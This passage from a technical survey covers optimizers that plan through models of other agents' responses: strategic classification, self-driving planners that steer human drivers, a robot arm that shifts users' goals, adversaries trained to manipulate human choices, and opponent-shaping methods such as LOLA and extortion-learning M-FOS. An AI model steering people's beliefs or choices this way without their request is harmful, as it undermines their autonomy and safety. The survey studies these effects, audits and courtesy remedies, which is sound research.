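| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR Analytics | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water Quality | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full gradient did better than the direct term alone on seven of the nine datasets, although several of the margins are within the error bars. On Mobile c36 it did more than 21 points worse, which made its average slightly lower, at 75.7 percent against 76.5. Geary and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the full gradient consistently does better. The influence term often helps, but simulating the response in the forward pass already brings part of the benefit.

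### Who pays for robustness

*Social burden* is the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. In the threshold example, it is zero at 0.6 and 0.18 at 1.1. In an earlier paper, *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) noted that robust classifiers can leave honest people to choose between manipulating their features and being misclassified. On the Give Me Some Credit loan data, robust training raised a neural network's accuracy under the strongest simulated gaming from 50.0 to 54.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered applications from 73.6 to 62.5 percent.

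A designer can add the burden to the loss. In the threshold example, lowering the threshold from 1.1 to 1.05 lets in 25 unqualified people but cuts the burden on qualified applicants by 19 percent. With many features the trade-off can be better, because classifiers of similar accuracy may impose very different burdens. On credit card data, Levanon and Rosenfeld added penalties for social burden, for low net benefit to users, and for leaving rejected applicants no way within their means to gain acceptance. With mild penalties, all three measures improved with little or no drop in accuracy.

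Training through a model of people's responses can also make their options worse. Levanon and Rosenfeld consider a bank that classifies applicants partly by how many credit cards they have. The bank also issues cards, so its fees and eligibility rules partly determine how hard that number is to change. In a synthetic test, they let training adjust the costs of changing two features along with the classifier. Accuracy rose from 72 to 97 percent, mainly because the cost of changing the feature that separated the two groups more than quadrupled. Unless the loss includes people's costs, the gradient favors raising them whenever that makes classification easier.

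### When people want the right answer

Some people change their features to get a correct prediction rather than a favourable one. A shopper who adjusts their profile on a clothing site probably wants better recommendations. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) call incentives *aligned* if some classifier does at least as well on altered features as the best classifier does on unaltered ones.

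They found that putting the altered features into a standard loss can fail even here. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y·score) with y equal to 1 or −1, penalizes both wrong decisions and correct ones made by a narrow margin. But people who move stop exactly at the decision boundary, so their margin is always zero and can't help training to choose between classifiers. The *strategic hinge* measures the margin from a person's original features instead:

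max(0, 1 − y(w·x + 2ỹ‖w‖)).

Here w is the classifier's weights, ỹ is the person's possibly mistaken belief about the right label, and 2 is the farthest anyone will move. The last term shifts the boundary, as the step from 0.6 to 1.1 did in the threshold example. It also contains the whole influence term in closed form, so this version needs no response layer.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a more general version on 290 shoppers' ratings of 300 coats, simulating shoppers who adjusted their profiles to fit their past experiences. This version was up to 6.4 percent more accurate than the standard hinge loss. In this setting, the gradient moves training toward a classifier that people can easily steer to the right answer, so the site benefits from explaining how its predictions work.

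### When changing makes people more qualified

According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), earlier work dealt mainly with people gaming classifiers, while Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) examined people who can actually improve. For example, an applicant who takes a course to impress an admissions office may also learn something from it.

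Suppose that in the threshold example anyone who raises their score to 0.6 really becomes qualified. With a threshold of 0.6, 250 people raise their scores and become qualified, so all 950 people accepted are qualified. With a threshold of 1.1, nobody new becomes qualified, and 250 people who were already qualified have to raise their scores to be accepted. No threshold from 0.6 to 1.1 produces any errors, so the gradient of the error is zero across that range. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't favour the threshold that helps the most people improve.

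If the chance of success rises gradually with the score, some thresholds are more accurate than others. For example, if the chance of success at score x is 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.6))), the most accurate threshold is about 0.95, and people's efforts to reach it produce about 77 additional successes. A threshold of 0.74 would produce about 121. The higher threshold is more accurate because people who stop there succeed 97 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent at 0.74, so their outcomes are easier to predict.

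*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the most accurate threshold in such cases always lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats every response as gaming, which are 0.6 and 1.1 here. The paper's training method estimates how a person's chance of a good outcome changes with their features. It then differentiates through both the person's response and the resulting change in that chance.

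On the test records of the ACS Income dataset, an ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to move and 1,330 to improve, with an error rate of 40.6 percent. A classifier that treated all responses as gaming led 794 to move and 725 to improve, with 19.5 percent error. The new method led 2,640 to move and 2,310 to improve, with 6.4 percent error. It had the lowest error on four of five datasets. On the synthetic dataset, a rival method led more people to improve, 238 against 192, though its error rate was higher than the new method's.

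Shrivastava and colleagues simulated both the moves and the improvements. They gave a person who raised a feature the same chance of success as people who already had that value in the old records, which treats correlation as causation. If a certificate predicts good work only because diligent people tend to earn one, the method will count buying it as improvement, and the classifier will reward it. They leave causal models that could distinguish correlation from causation to future work. When the relation between features and outcomes is too hard to learn, they recommend the classifier that treats every response as gaming, because under their assumptions it never has a higher error than one that ignores responses. In the threshold example, that classifier sets the threshold at 1.1, and nobody new becomes qualified.

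### Do people respond this way?

The standard model assumes that everyone knows the rule, works out which sufficient change takes the least effort, and makes exactly that change. If the threshold is 1.1, then 250 applicants should score exactly 1.1 and nobody should score between 0.6 and 1.1. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such patterns in earlier studies. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no jumps at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. New York school exams did show jumps at the passing scores, but these came from teachers, who knew the cutoffs and controlled the marks, and they disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

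If the model overstates how many people respond, much of the harm falls on qualified applicants. Suppose only 40 percent of applicants in the threshold example ever change their scores. A threshold of 0.6 then makes 100 errors, all unqualified people who are admitted, while a threshold of 1.1 makes 150, all qualified people who are rejected because they didn't know they had to raise their scores or couldn't. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of response models, the standard model leads to the highest threshold and the greatest social burden. They also proved that if even a small share of people never respond, no threshold is stable and retraining moves it back and forth.

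They instead propose a *noisy response* model, in which each person aims at the threshold plus a random error. The population's response then changes smoothly with the threshold, so stable classifiers exist and gradients are better behaved. The best threshold is also lower than in the standard model.

Experiments with real people support the idea that responses are noisy, but they also show consistent biases. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people how much weight a college admissions system gave to each part of an application, and asked them to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. When there were two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people chose an optimal division. When there were four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did, and people gave the most important part about four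 hours too few on average. Such mistakes don't always help the institution, because qualified people may fall short of admission while unqualified people overshoot and get in.

People can also be wrong about where the threshold is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines whether a firm can rely on a robust classifier while keeping it secret, which it can't in the threshold example. If applicants believe the threshold is 0.8 when it is 1.1, qualified people who start below 0.8 move only up to 0.8, those between 0.8 and 1.1 don't move, and the programme rejects all 250 of them. People can't respond at all when the relevant facts are already settled. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) limits its model to continuing choices such as paying taxes, and excludes past crimes and medical diagnoses.

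The best evidence that response models can work outside simulations comes from a field experiment in Kenya. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people a phone app that imitated digital lending apps, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. Over several months, the researchers paid participants to change particular habits, such as how many texts they sent, to estimate how hard each change was. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to manipulate their behavior as those at the 10th.

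The researchers then trained rules to predict traits such as income, assuming that people shift their habits by C⁻¹β, where β is the rule's weights and C is the matrix of estimated costs. This response has no jumps because the payoff rises steadily with the prediction. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a trait such as high income. When participants learned the details of the rule, ordinary rules lost 23 percent of their predictive performance on average, while rules trained to account for the response lost about 8 percent.

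Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the standard model. Participants who knew the rule tended to change their phone habits in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, and those who didn't know it often moved in the wrong direction. The two readings are compatible because a response model can improve a rule without predicting what each person will do. But phone habits were weak predictors of income to begin with, explaining only about 2 percent of its variation, and the experiment tested cash rewards, not loans. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) is a revised version of the experimental study.

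## Planning through a model of another person's choices

A self-driving car has to deal with another driver's responses continually, whereas the designer of a classifier sets one rule and lets people respond to it. The car's planner can still differentiate through the other driver's responses in much the same way, and the gradient then adjusts the car's plan during the drive instead of training a network. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built such a planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. It changed what other drivers did, using manoeuvres that nobody had programmed.

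### The derivative of a driver's reply

Self-driving cars traditionally predict where other vehicles will go and plan to stay out of their way. In this planner, the prediction depends on the car's own plan. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the method in four steps:

1. People drive in a simulator, and *inverse reinforcement learning* finds a reward function that their driving comes close to maximizing. It might reward speed and penalize getting too close to other cars.
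2. On the road, the program takes a candidate plan for the car's next few actions and computes the reply that would maximize the other driver's learned reward.
3. It calculates the car's own reward for the plan and the reply together, and the gradient of that reward with respect to the plan.
4. It improves the plan using this gradient, carries out the first action and returns to step 2.

If u_R is the car's plan, u_H the driver's actions and R_R the car's reward, the gradient is

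dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R),

where u_H* is the driver's best reply. The first part is the direct term and the second is the influence term, whose last factor comes from implicit differentiation, as in strategic classification.

The model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan, treats it as fixed and never tries to influence the car in return. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that drivers can usually guess what a car will do over the short planning horizon.

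A simplified merge shows the effect of the influence term. Suppose a car pulls in front of a driver, leaving a gap of g metres, and the driver brakes to add another h metres. The target gap for both is 20 metres. The driver's cost is h² for braking plus (20 − g − h)² for the missing distance. The driver minimises this cost by choosing h = (20 − g)/2, which adds back half a metre for every metre the car takes off the gap. The car's cost is g² for the acceleration needed to get ahead, plus the same (20 − g − h)².

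| How the planner treats the driver | Gap the car leaves | Gap the driver adds | Car's cost | Driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an obstacle that never brakes | 10 m | 5 m | 125 | 50 |
| Predicts the reply but holds it constant in the gradient | 6.7 m | 6.7 m | 89 | 89 |
| Predicts the reply and differentiates through it | 4 m | 8 m | 80 | 128 |

At 6.7 metres the direct term is zero, but the influence term still favours a smaller gap because the driver will make up half the difference. Following the full gradient down to 4 metres lowers the car's cost by 10 percent and raises the driver's by 44 percent. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the gap stays at 4 metres.

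### Steering with and without a request

In the clearest case of unrequested influence on another person, a car rewarded for reaching its destination quickly merged in front of another driver because the model predicted that the driver would brake. Sadigh and colleagues' poster on the same work shows that a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind instead.

In the other well-known examples, the designers rewarded an effect on the driver, and the optimizer found actions that produced it. When the reward included a penalty on the square of the driver's speed, the car moved in front of the driver to slow them down. When the reward depended on the driver's position across the road, the car blocked two lanes so that the driver moved into the third. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a junction where the car's reward was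 higher if the other person went first. Instead of just waiting, the car backed up slightly, which made it safer for the other person to go. The program contained no rules for signalling, although the movement looks like a polite signal. Backing up raised the predicted reward because the modelled driver would respond by going ahead.

Sadigh tested three of these requested effects on ten people, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The baseline in each scenario was a car rewarded only for its own speed and safety. People drove more slowly when the car's reward favoured that, moved to whichever side the reward specified, and went first at the junction more often (p < 0.001 in each case). However, their speeds didn't match those of a simulated driver that followed the model exactly.

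That study used the same learned reward for all drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also let the car infer what kind of driver it faced. The program tracked the probability that the driver was attentive, and the car earned extra reward for actions that reduced the uncertainty. Going from 50 to 90 percent confidence, for example, gains 0.53 bits of information. Attentive and distracted people react differently when a car edges into their lane, brakes in front of them or inches into a junction, so the car made these moves to tell them apart.

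In a test described in Sadigh's thesis, eight people either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. Probing identified their state more accurately than passive observation. The car also backed off when its probing indicated that the driver was distracted. But Sadigh reports that in the simulator, the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it, despite the ordinary safety terms in its reward.

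In one simulation, the car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether a driver wanted to merge. This probing also let the driver merge sooner, although the car's reward included nothing for helping.

### Leaving out the reply derivative

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, split planning between two layers. The tactical layer plans half a second ahead with a detailed model of the vehicles. It predicts the driver's reply but sets ∂u_H*/∂u_R to roughly zero at each gradient step, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient on the reply. It then alternates between updating the car's plan and the predicted reply, as in the middle row of the merging table.

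Fisac and colleagues found that leaving out the influence term made the car less aggressive and reduced the computation needed. When they put the term back in a difficult merge, the car began to change lanes before it had overtaken the other vehicle, and the two collided. One version of the planner became similarly aggressive in an overtaking test, but in other situations the term made no difference. They attribute the aggression to the assumption that the driver already knows the car's plan and will make room in advance.

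Even without the derivative, the planner still relies on that assumption to predict the other person's response. In another test, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical layer's horizon to two seconds and ran it without the second layer, behind a driver who kept a slow, constant speed. The planner predicted at every step that the driver would accelerate out of the way, and the car had to brake abruptly.

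The second, strategic layer looks five seconds ahead using simplified physics. It models how likely the driver is to take each action in response to the car's current action, and calculates the long-term value of every situation on a grid. The tactical layer adds to its own objective the value of the situation at the end of its half-second plan. Through this value, the car's influence over the driver still affects the plan, much as a critic brings in effects beyond the end of a short rollout.

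In the overtaking test, the car drove up close behind a slower vehicle because the strategic layer predicted that this could pressure the driver into changing lanes. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car changed lanes itself and overtook. The strategic layer finds such tactics by comparing the values of different actions, so it doesn't need the derivative that the tactical layer leaves out.

The car relied more on the driver's cooperation when the driver was modeled as more predictable. It overtook when the parameter that controls predictability was at its usual setting of 1, but stayed behind when the setting was below 0.3, which makes the driver's choices more random. These experiments all used simulated drivers, so they don't show how real people would react to the tailgating.

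### A cost for inconveniencing others

A designer can keep the driver's reply in the plan and charge the car for the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

λ × max(0, driver's cost given the car's plan − driver's cost in a reference case).

The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts. Because of the maximum, the car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the reference case but is not rewarded for making them better off.

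Sun and colleagues solve the planning problem by alternately holding the car's actions and the driver's fixed, so they also leave out the derivative of the reply. In the merging example, with an empty road as the reference case and λ = 1, this method widens the gap the car leaves from 6.7 to 10 metres and cuts the driver's cost from 89 to 50. Holding the reply constant doesn't weaken the courtesy term's own gradient, because the driver has already chosen the reply with the lowest cost, and a slight change in braking has almost no effect on that cost.

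Without the courtesy term, the simulated car cut in closely and forced the driver to brake. With it, the car left more room, or merged behind the driver if they were going fast enough. At a junction, the car turned left across the driver's path without the term and waited with it.

The choice of reference case can reverse the result. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car is absent, the car does whatever is best for the driver, or the car carries on as before. Suppose the driver wants to turn right into the path of the oncoming car. In the first two cases, the driver could turn immediately, so the courteous car slows down to allow it. In the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car incurs no courtesy penalty by going first and does not give way.

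Courtesy toward one person can also lead the car to influence another person's behavior. In one simulation, the car had to use the driver's lane to pass an obstacle, and a third vehicle was behind the car. At a high enough weight on courtesy, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the driver had passed, because the cost function included courtesy only toward the driver.

Sun and colleagues tested whether people are courteous in this sense by fitting cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway. The function with the courtesy term predicted the paths of 53 other lane changes more accurately. This result supports using that function to predict how people drive, but it doesn't show how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues say that the right weight for the courtesy term is hard to set, and that copying human drivers may not give the best answer.

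### Planning over what people learn

So far, the modelled driver's reward has stayed the same whatever the car does. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models people whose beliefs and goals change with experience. The paper's robot arm combines a person's hand-gesture commands with its own corrections in equal parts. A neural network predicts how each experience will change the person's *internal model*, which can be their idea of how the arm moves, their goal or their preferred way of reaching that goal.

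Tian and colleagues train this network on recordings of people learning a task. They can't observe a person's internal model directly, so they train the network to find a learning process that makes the recorded actions likely. The gradient passes through a formula for how a person with a given internal model would act. Tian and colleagues then train the robot's policy with PPO, using the learned network as part of the simulated environment. The gradient through the person's choices therefore helps train the network, but the policy learns to influence people by trial and error.

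In two simulations, the robot changed what people wanted, although it was rewarded only for doing the task properly and intervening as little as possible. In the first, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one had enough room. In the second, a person preferred to reach straight for a cup, although the robot was more likely to grasp it from above. In both, the robot made strong corrections early on, which shifted the person's goal or preference and reduced the need for help later.

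By contrast, a robot that treated the person's goal as fixed corrected too weakly to change it, and eventually just carried out the person's commands. Suppose a firm correction incurs a penalty of 3 and changes the person's goal to match the robot's, while continued disagreement incurs a penalty of 1 on each of ten steps. The correction has no later benefit in a plan that assumes goals never change, but it avoids a total penalty of 10 in a plan that models the person's learning.

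These robots had correct information about the trays and the cup, so changing the person's mind improved the outcome of the task. The same planning would work just as well for a robot with the wrong goal. Recommender systems that shift users' preferences raise a similar problem.

Tian and colleagues tested teaching on real people, but didn't test changes in their goals or preferences. They recorded 12 people to fit the learning model, then had 10 others steer a real robot arm that drifted to one side. The robot's teaching reward explicitly favoured bringing the person's internal model into line with the arm's true behaviour. At first the robot exaggerated the drift so people would notice it sooner. Participants' commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without (p = 0.001). But they didn't report performing better or understanding the arm better, perhaps because each trial lasted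 only about a minute.

### An adversary trained on imitated people

An optimizer can also learn to steer people's choices without differentiating through a model of those choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple task. A second program, the adversary, then played against this network and learned which moves pushed the network's choices toward a target. Finally, the adversary played against real people.

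They used three tasks:

- In a *bandit task*, people repeatedly choose between options that sometimes pay a reward. The adversary decides which choices will pay and tries to make people favour one option.
- In a *go/no-go task*, people press a button for one signal and hold back for another. The adversary arranges the signals to cause mistakes.
- In a *trust task*, people invest money with a partner over several rounds. The adversary plays the partner and decides how much to repay, either to maximize its own earnings or to make the two players' earnings even.

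In the bandit and trust tasks, the adversary was a *deep Q-network*, a neural network used as a learned score function, so no gradient had to pass from the imitated person's choices back to the adversary. The models of people had only ten recurrent units for the bandit task, eight for go/no-go and three for the trust task, but adversaries trained against them still steered real people in all three tasks.

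In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined how such steering works in the bandit and go/no-go tasks. They fitted four-unit networks to people's choices and looked for the level at which preference for an option settles if that option keeps giving no reward. This level was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under adversarial rewards. If these numbers are read as log-odds, the probability of choosing the option rose from 44 to 75 percent. People would normally come to avoid the option slightly, but after the adversary's treatment they would keep choosing it without a reward. These percentages come from the fitted networks, not from counts of people's actual choices.

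About 36 percent of people resisted the steering. They had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand, and the correlation between people's initial settling point and their susceptibility was −0.60. George and colleagues propose an audit that fits a small network to each user's records, calculates the settling point and flags it if it drifts outside the normal range. An auditor would need records of unsteered behaviour to establish that range, and ordinary changes in what people find rewarding might also cause drift. The audit doesn't depend on how the adversary learned, so it could apply equally to steering learned through gradients.

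### From modelled people to real ones

The driving, teaching and adversarial experiments produced the requested effects in real people, even though their models of people were crude. Steering people's behavior requires a model that gets the direction of their reactions roughly right, and most drivers do slow down when a car cuts in. Safety depends on the size and timing of the reaction, which are harder to predict.

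*A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) compared a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning with observed human driving. The model predicted the right tactical behaviour, such as whether to change lanes, only 40 percent of the time, and its finer control of the vehicle was also inconsistent with how people drove. A planner that differentiates through such a model can exploit its errors, as policies do in inaccurate world models. In the merging example, if the model overestimated how readily drivers brake, the car would leave too small a gap.

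A successful merge can also be unpleasant for the other driver. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) criticize the original driving study for relying mainly on coarse outcomes, such as whether a person yielded, and on inspecting average paths by eye. They had people merge in a simulator with a car run by Sadigh and colleagues' controller, using merges between two human drivers as the baseline. Besides merging success, they measured how safe people felt, how hard they had to work and how aggressive or predictable the other car seemed. They found important differences in drivers' experience that the usual tests of speed, safety margins and collisions leave out.

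## Differentiating through other agents' learning

Tian and colleagues' robot arm relied on a learned estimate of how people change with experience. When the other agent is a program trained by gradient descent, a developer can write down its learning rule exactly and differentiate it. *Opponent shaping* uses this to let an agent account for how its own parameters affect another agent's next parameter update. The "opponent" is often a potential partner, since most of these studies use games in which both players can gain.

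### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, LOLA. Two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns V₁ and V₂, and each return depends on both sets of parameters. A *naive learner* improves its own return and treats the other agent as fixed. If agent 2 is naive and has step size η, its next update is

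Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

A naive agent 1 would likewise follow ∂V₁/∂θ₁. A LOLA agent instead maximizes the return it will get after agent 2's next update, which for small updates is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Agent 2's update depends on V₂, and V₂ depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can differentiate through it. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant in the backward pass. With step size δ, the LOLA update is then

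θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The naive gradient is the direct term, and LOLA adds an influence term, usually called the *shaping term*. The mixed second derivative in this term measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's parameters.

### How shaping makes reciprocity pay

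The standard test is the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability u if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability v if it defected. Over many rounds, agent 1 cooperates at the rate uq + v(1 − q), so the average payoffs are

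V₁ = −2 − [uq + v(1 − q)] + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2[uq + v(1 − q)].

The derivative of V₂ with respect to q is 2(u − v) − 1. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate only if agent 1's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after agent 2 cooperates (u) than after it defects (v).

If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 0.25, the gradients for agent 1 are as follows.

| Agent 1's method | Gradient for u | Gradient for v |
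|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicts agent 2's update but puts a stop-gradient on it | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| LOLA | +0.5 | −1.5 |

A naive agent 1 learns to defect whatever agent 2 does, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 each time. LOLA's shaping term adds 1 to the gradient for u and subtracts 1 from the gradient for v, so agent 1 learns to reward cooperation and punish defection. Once u exceeds v by more than 0.5, agent 2's gradient points towards cooperation.

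The shaping term is proportional to η. If η is below 0.125, the term is too small to outweigh what agent 1 loses by cooperating, and LOLA lowers u as well. Agent 1 benefits from reciprocating only if it expects the other agent to learn fast enough.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents that remembered the previous round, running each method 50 times. Naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, defecting almost constantly, and LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. LOLA agents usually learned *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The estimated probability of tit-for-tat was 81 percent for LOLA and 20.8 percent for naive learning. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

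A separate comparison paired different kinds of learner.

| Pairing | Average payoffs per round |
|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 each |
| Naive and LOLA | Naive −1.54, LOLA −1.28 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 each |
| LOLA and a version that expects to face LOLA | LOLA −1.14, the other −1.17 |

A naive learner does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, but the LOLA agent gets the larger share of the gain. When an agent went one level further and tried to anticipate a LOLA agent's learning, both agents ended up worse off.

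### When both agents expect the other to yield

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) studies LookAhead, the method in the middle row of the first table. LookAhead has strong convergence guarantees, but it mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma because the stop-gradient removes the pressure to steer the other agent.

They also showed that LOLA can miss outcomes that are good for both agents. In their tandem game, two cyclists share a bicycle but face opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Each prefers to pedal forward, but the bicycle works only if their efforts roughly cancel. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. A LOLA cyclist pedals harder because it predicts that this will make the other ease off. When both do this, neither eases off,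 and with a learning rate of 0.1 they settle at x + y = 1.33, with an average loss of 0.44.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, *stable opponent shaping* (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a weight p between 0 and 1, which amounts to a partial stop-gradient. SOS lowers p when the shaping term opposes the LookAhead direction too strongly or when the agents are close to a fixed point of naive learning. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable fixed points from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough. In experiments, it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA and brought the average loss in the tandem game to zero.

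Each LOLA agent wrongly assumes that the other is naive, which may explain LOLA's failure. A developer could correct this by having each agent expect a LOLA opponent, or an opponent that expects a LOLA opponent, and so on, but *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) showed that these predictions can diverge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1 and both cyclists at rest, the predicted change in the other cyclist's force is 2, 6, 14 and then 30 at successive levels of reasoning.

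COLA avoids this regress by training two neural networks, one for each agent's update. The training loss measures how far each update is from the correct shaping response to the other, so when the loss is zero, both agents predict each other accurately. Willi and colleagues proved that even then the agents can miss the stable fixed points of the tandem game. The mistaken assumption is therefore not the only cause of the problem, because agents that predict each other's next update correctly can still try to shape each other too strongly.

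Accurate predictions did help COLA converge at higher *look-ahead rates*, the learning rates that each agent assumes for the other. Willi and colleagues tested this in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA consistently reached the fair split. At low rates, every method reached the unfair split and defected in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who rejects an offer loses money immediately, so rejection, like reciprocity, benefits a player only if the other player's learning responds strongly enough.

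### The same policy with different parameters

LOLA's result also depends on how a policy is parameterized. In the worked example, if agent 2's cooperation rate q is stored as a parameter φ, with q = φ/2, agent 2 behaves as before. But its gradient with respect to φ is half as large, and each change in φ moves q half as far, so the predicted change in q is a quarter as large for the same η. The shaping term falls from 1 to 0.25, the gradient for u becomes −0.25, and LOLA learns to defect.

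Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found this problem in practice. LOLA always learned tit-for-tat when each policy was a table of five probabilities and the researchers had tuned the settings. It never learned tit-for-tat when they applied an invertible transformation to the parameters, although the same policies were still available. With neural networks, it often learned to defect.

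POLA, a method by Zhao and colleagues, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. Each agent looks for the policy with the best return after subtracting a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour, and assumes the other agent does the same. Zhao and colleagues proved that if each of these optimization problems has a single solution, two agents that behave identically before the update will also behave identically after it, even if their parameters differ. Solving the problems exactly is usually impractical, so the practical versions of POLA take many gradient steps per update and need many simulated games.

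With recurrent networks that could remember the whole game, POLA pairs nearly always cooperated with each other, while LOLA pairs often defected. POLA agents also defected against an opponent that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional.

POLA makes it easier to shape an opponent whose parameters are hidden, because any model that reproduces the opponent's behaviour works. LOLA can also use a model fitted to observed actions, but its agents cooperated less that way in the Coin Game. In this game, two agents on a small grid get a point for any coin they collect, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they could read each other's parameters and about 60 percent when they had to infer them.

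Both methods still require the other agent's payoffs and a correct model of how it learns. They also account for only one or a few updates, so their gradients omit the benefit of a concession that helps only after fifty.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) removed these requirements by treating the other agent's learning as part of the environment. Its method, M-FOS, plays a *meta-game* in which each move is to choose a policy for a whole episode. After the episode, the other agent updates its parameters by whatever rule it uses, and M-FOS chooses its next policy. After, say, 100 episodes, PPO or an evolutionary search adjusts M-FOS to increase its total return. No gradient passes through the other agent's update, but M-FOS is still trained to influence that update because the total return includes rewards from later episodes,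 which the update affects.

Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round, well above the −1 of mutual cooperation. Against LOLA it averaged −0.73. M-FOS had learned *extortion*, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In the worked example, suppose agent 1 sets u to 0.6 and v to 0. Agent 2 gets −2 if it always defects and −1.8 if it always cooperates, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate, which gives agent 1 −0.6. As u approaches 0.5, agent 1's payoff approaches −0.5 and agent 2 gains almost nothing from cooperating.

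According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once the learner was consistently cooperating, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the learner's behaviour oscillated in response.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents SHAPER, a simpler version of M-FOS. A single recurrent network plays the game and keeps its memory across episodes, so it can observe how the other agent is learning.

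*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the learning rule itself. After each match, its system, DUOS, takes the agent's own experience and payoff table as input and outputs a change to the log-odds of cooperating in each of five situations: the first round and the four possible results of the previous round. A separate policy network is adjusted to match.

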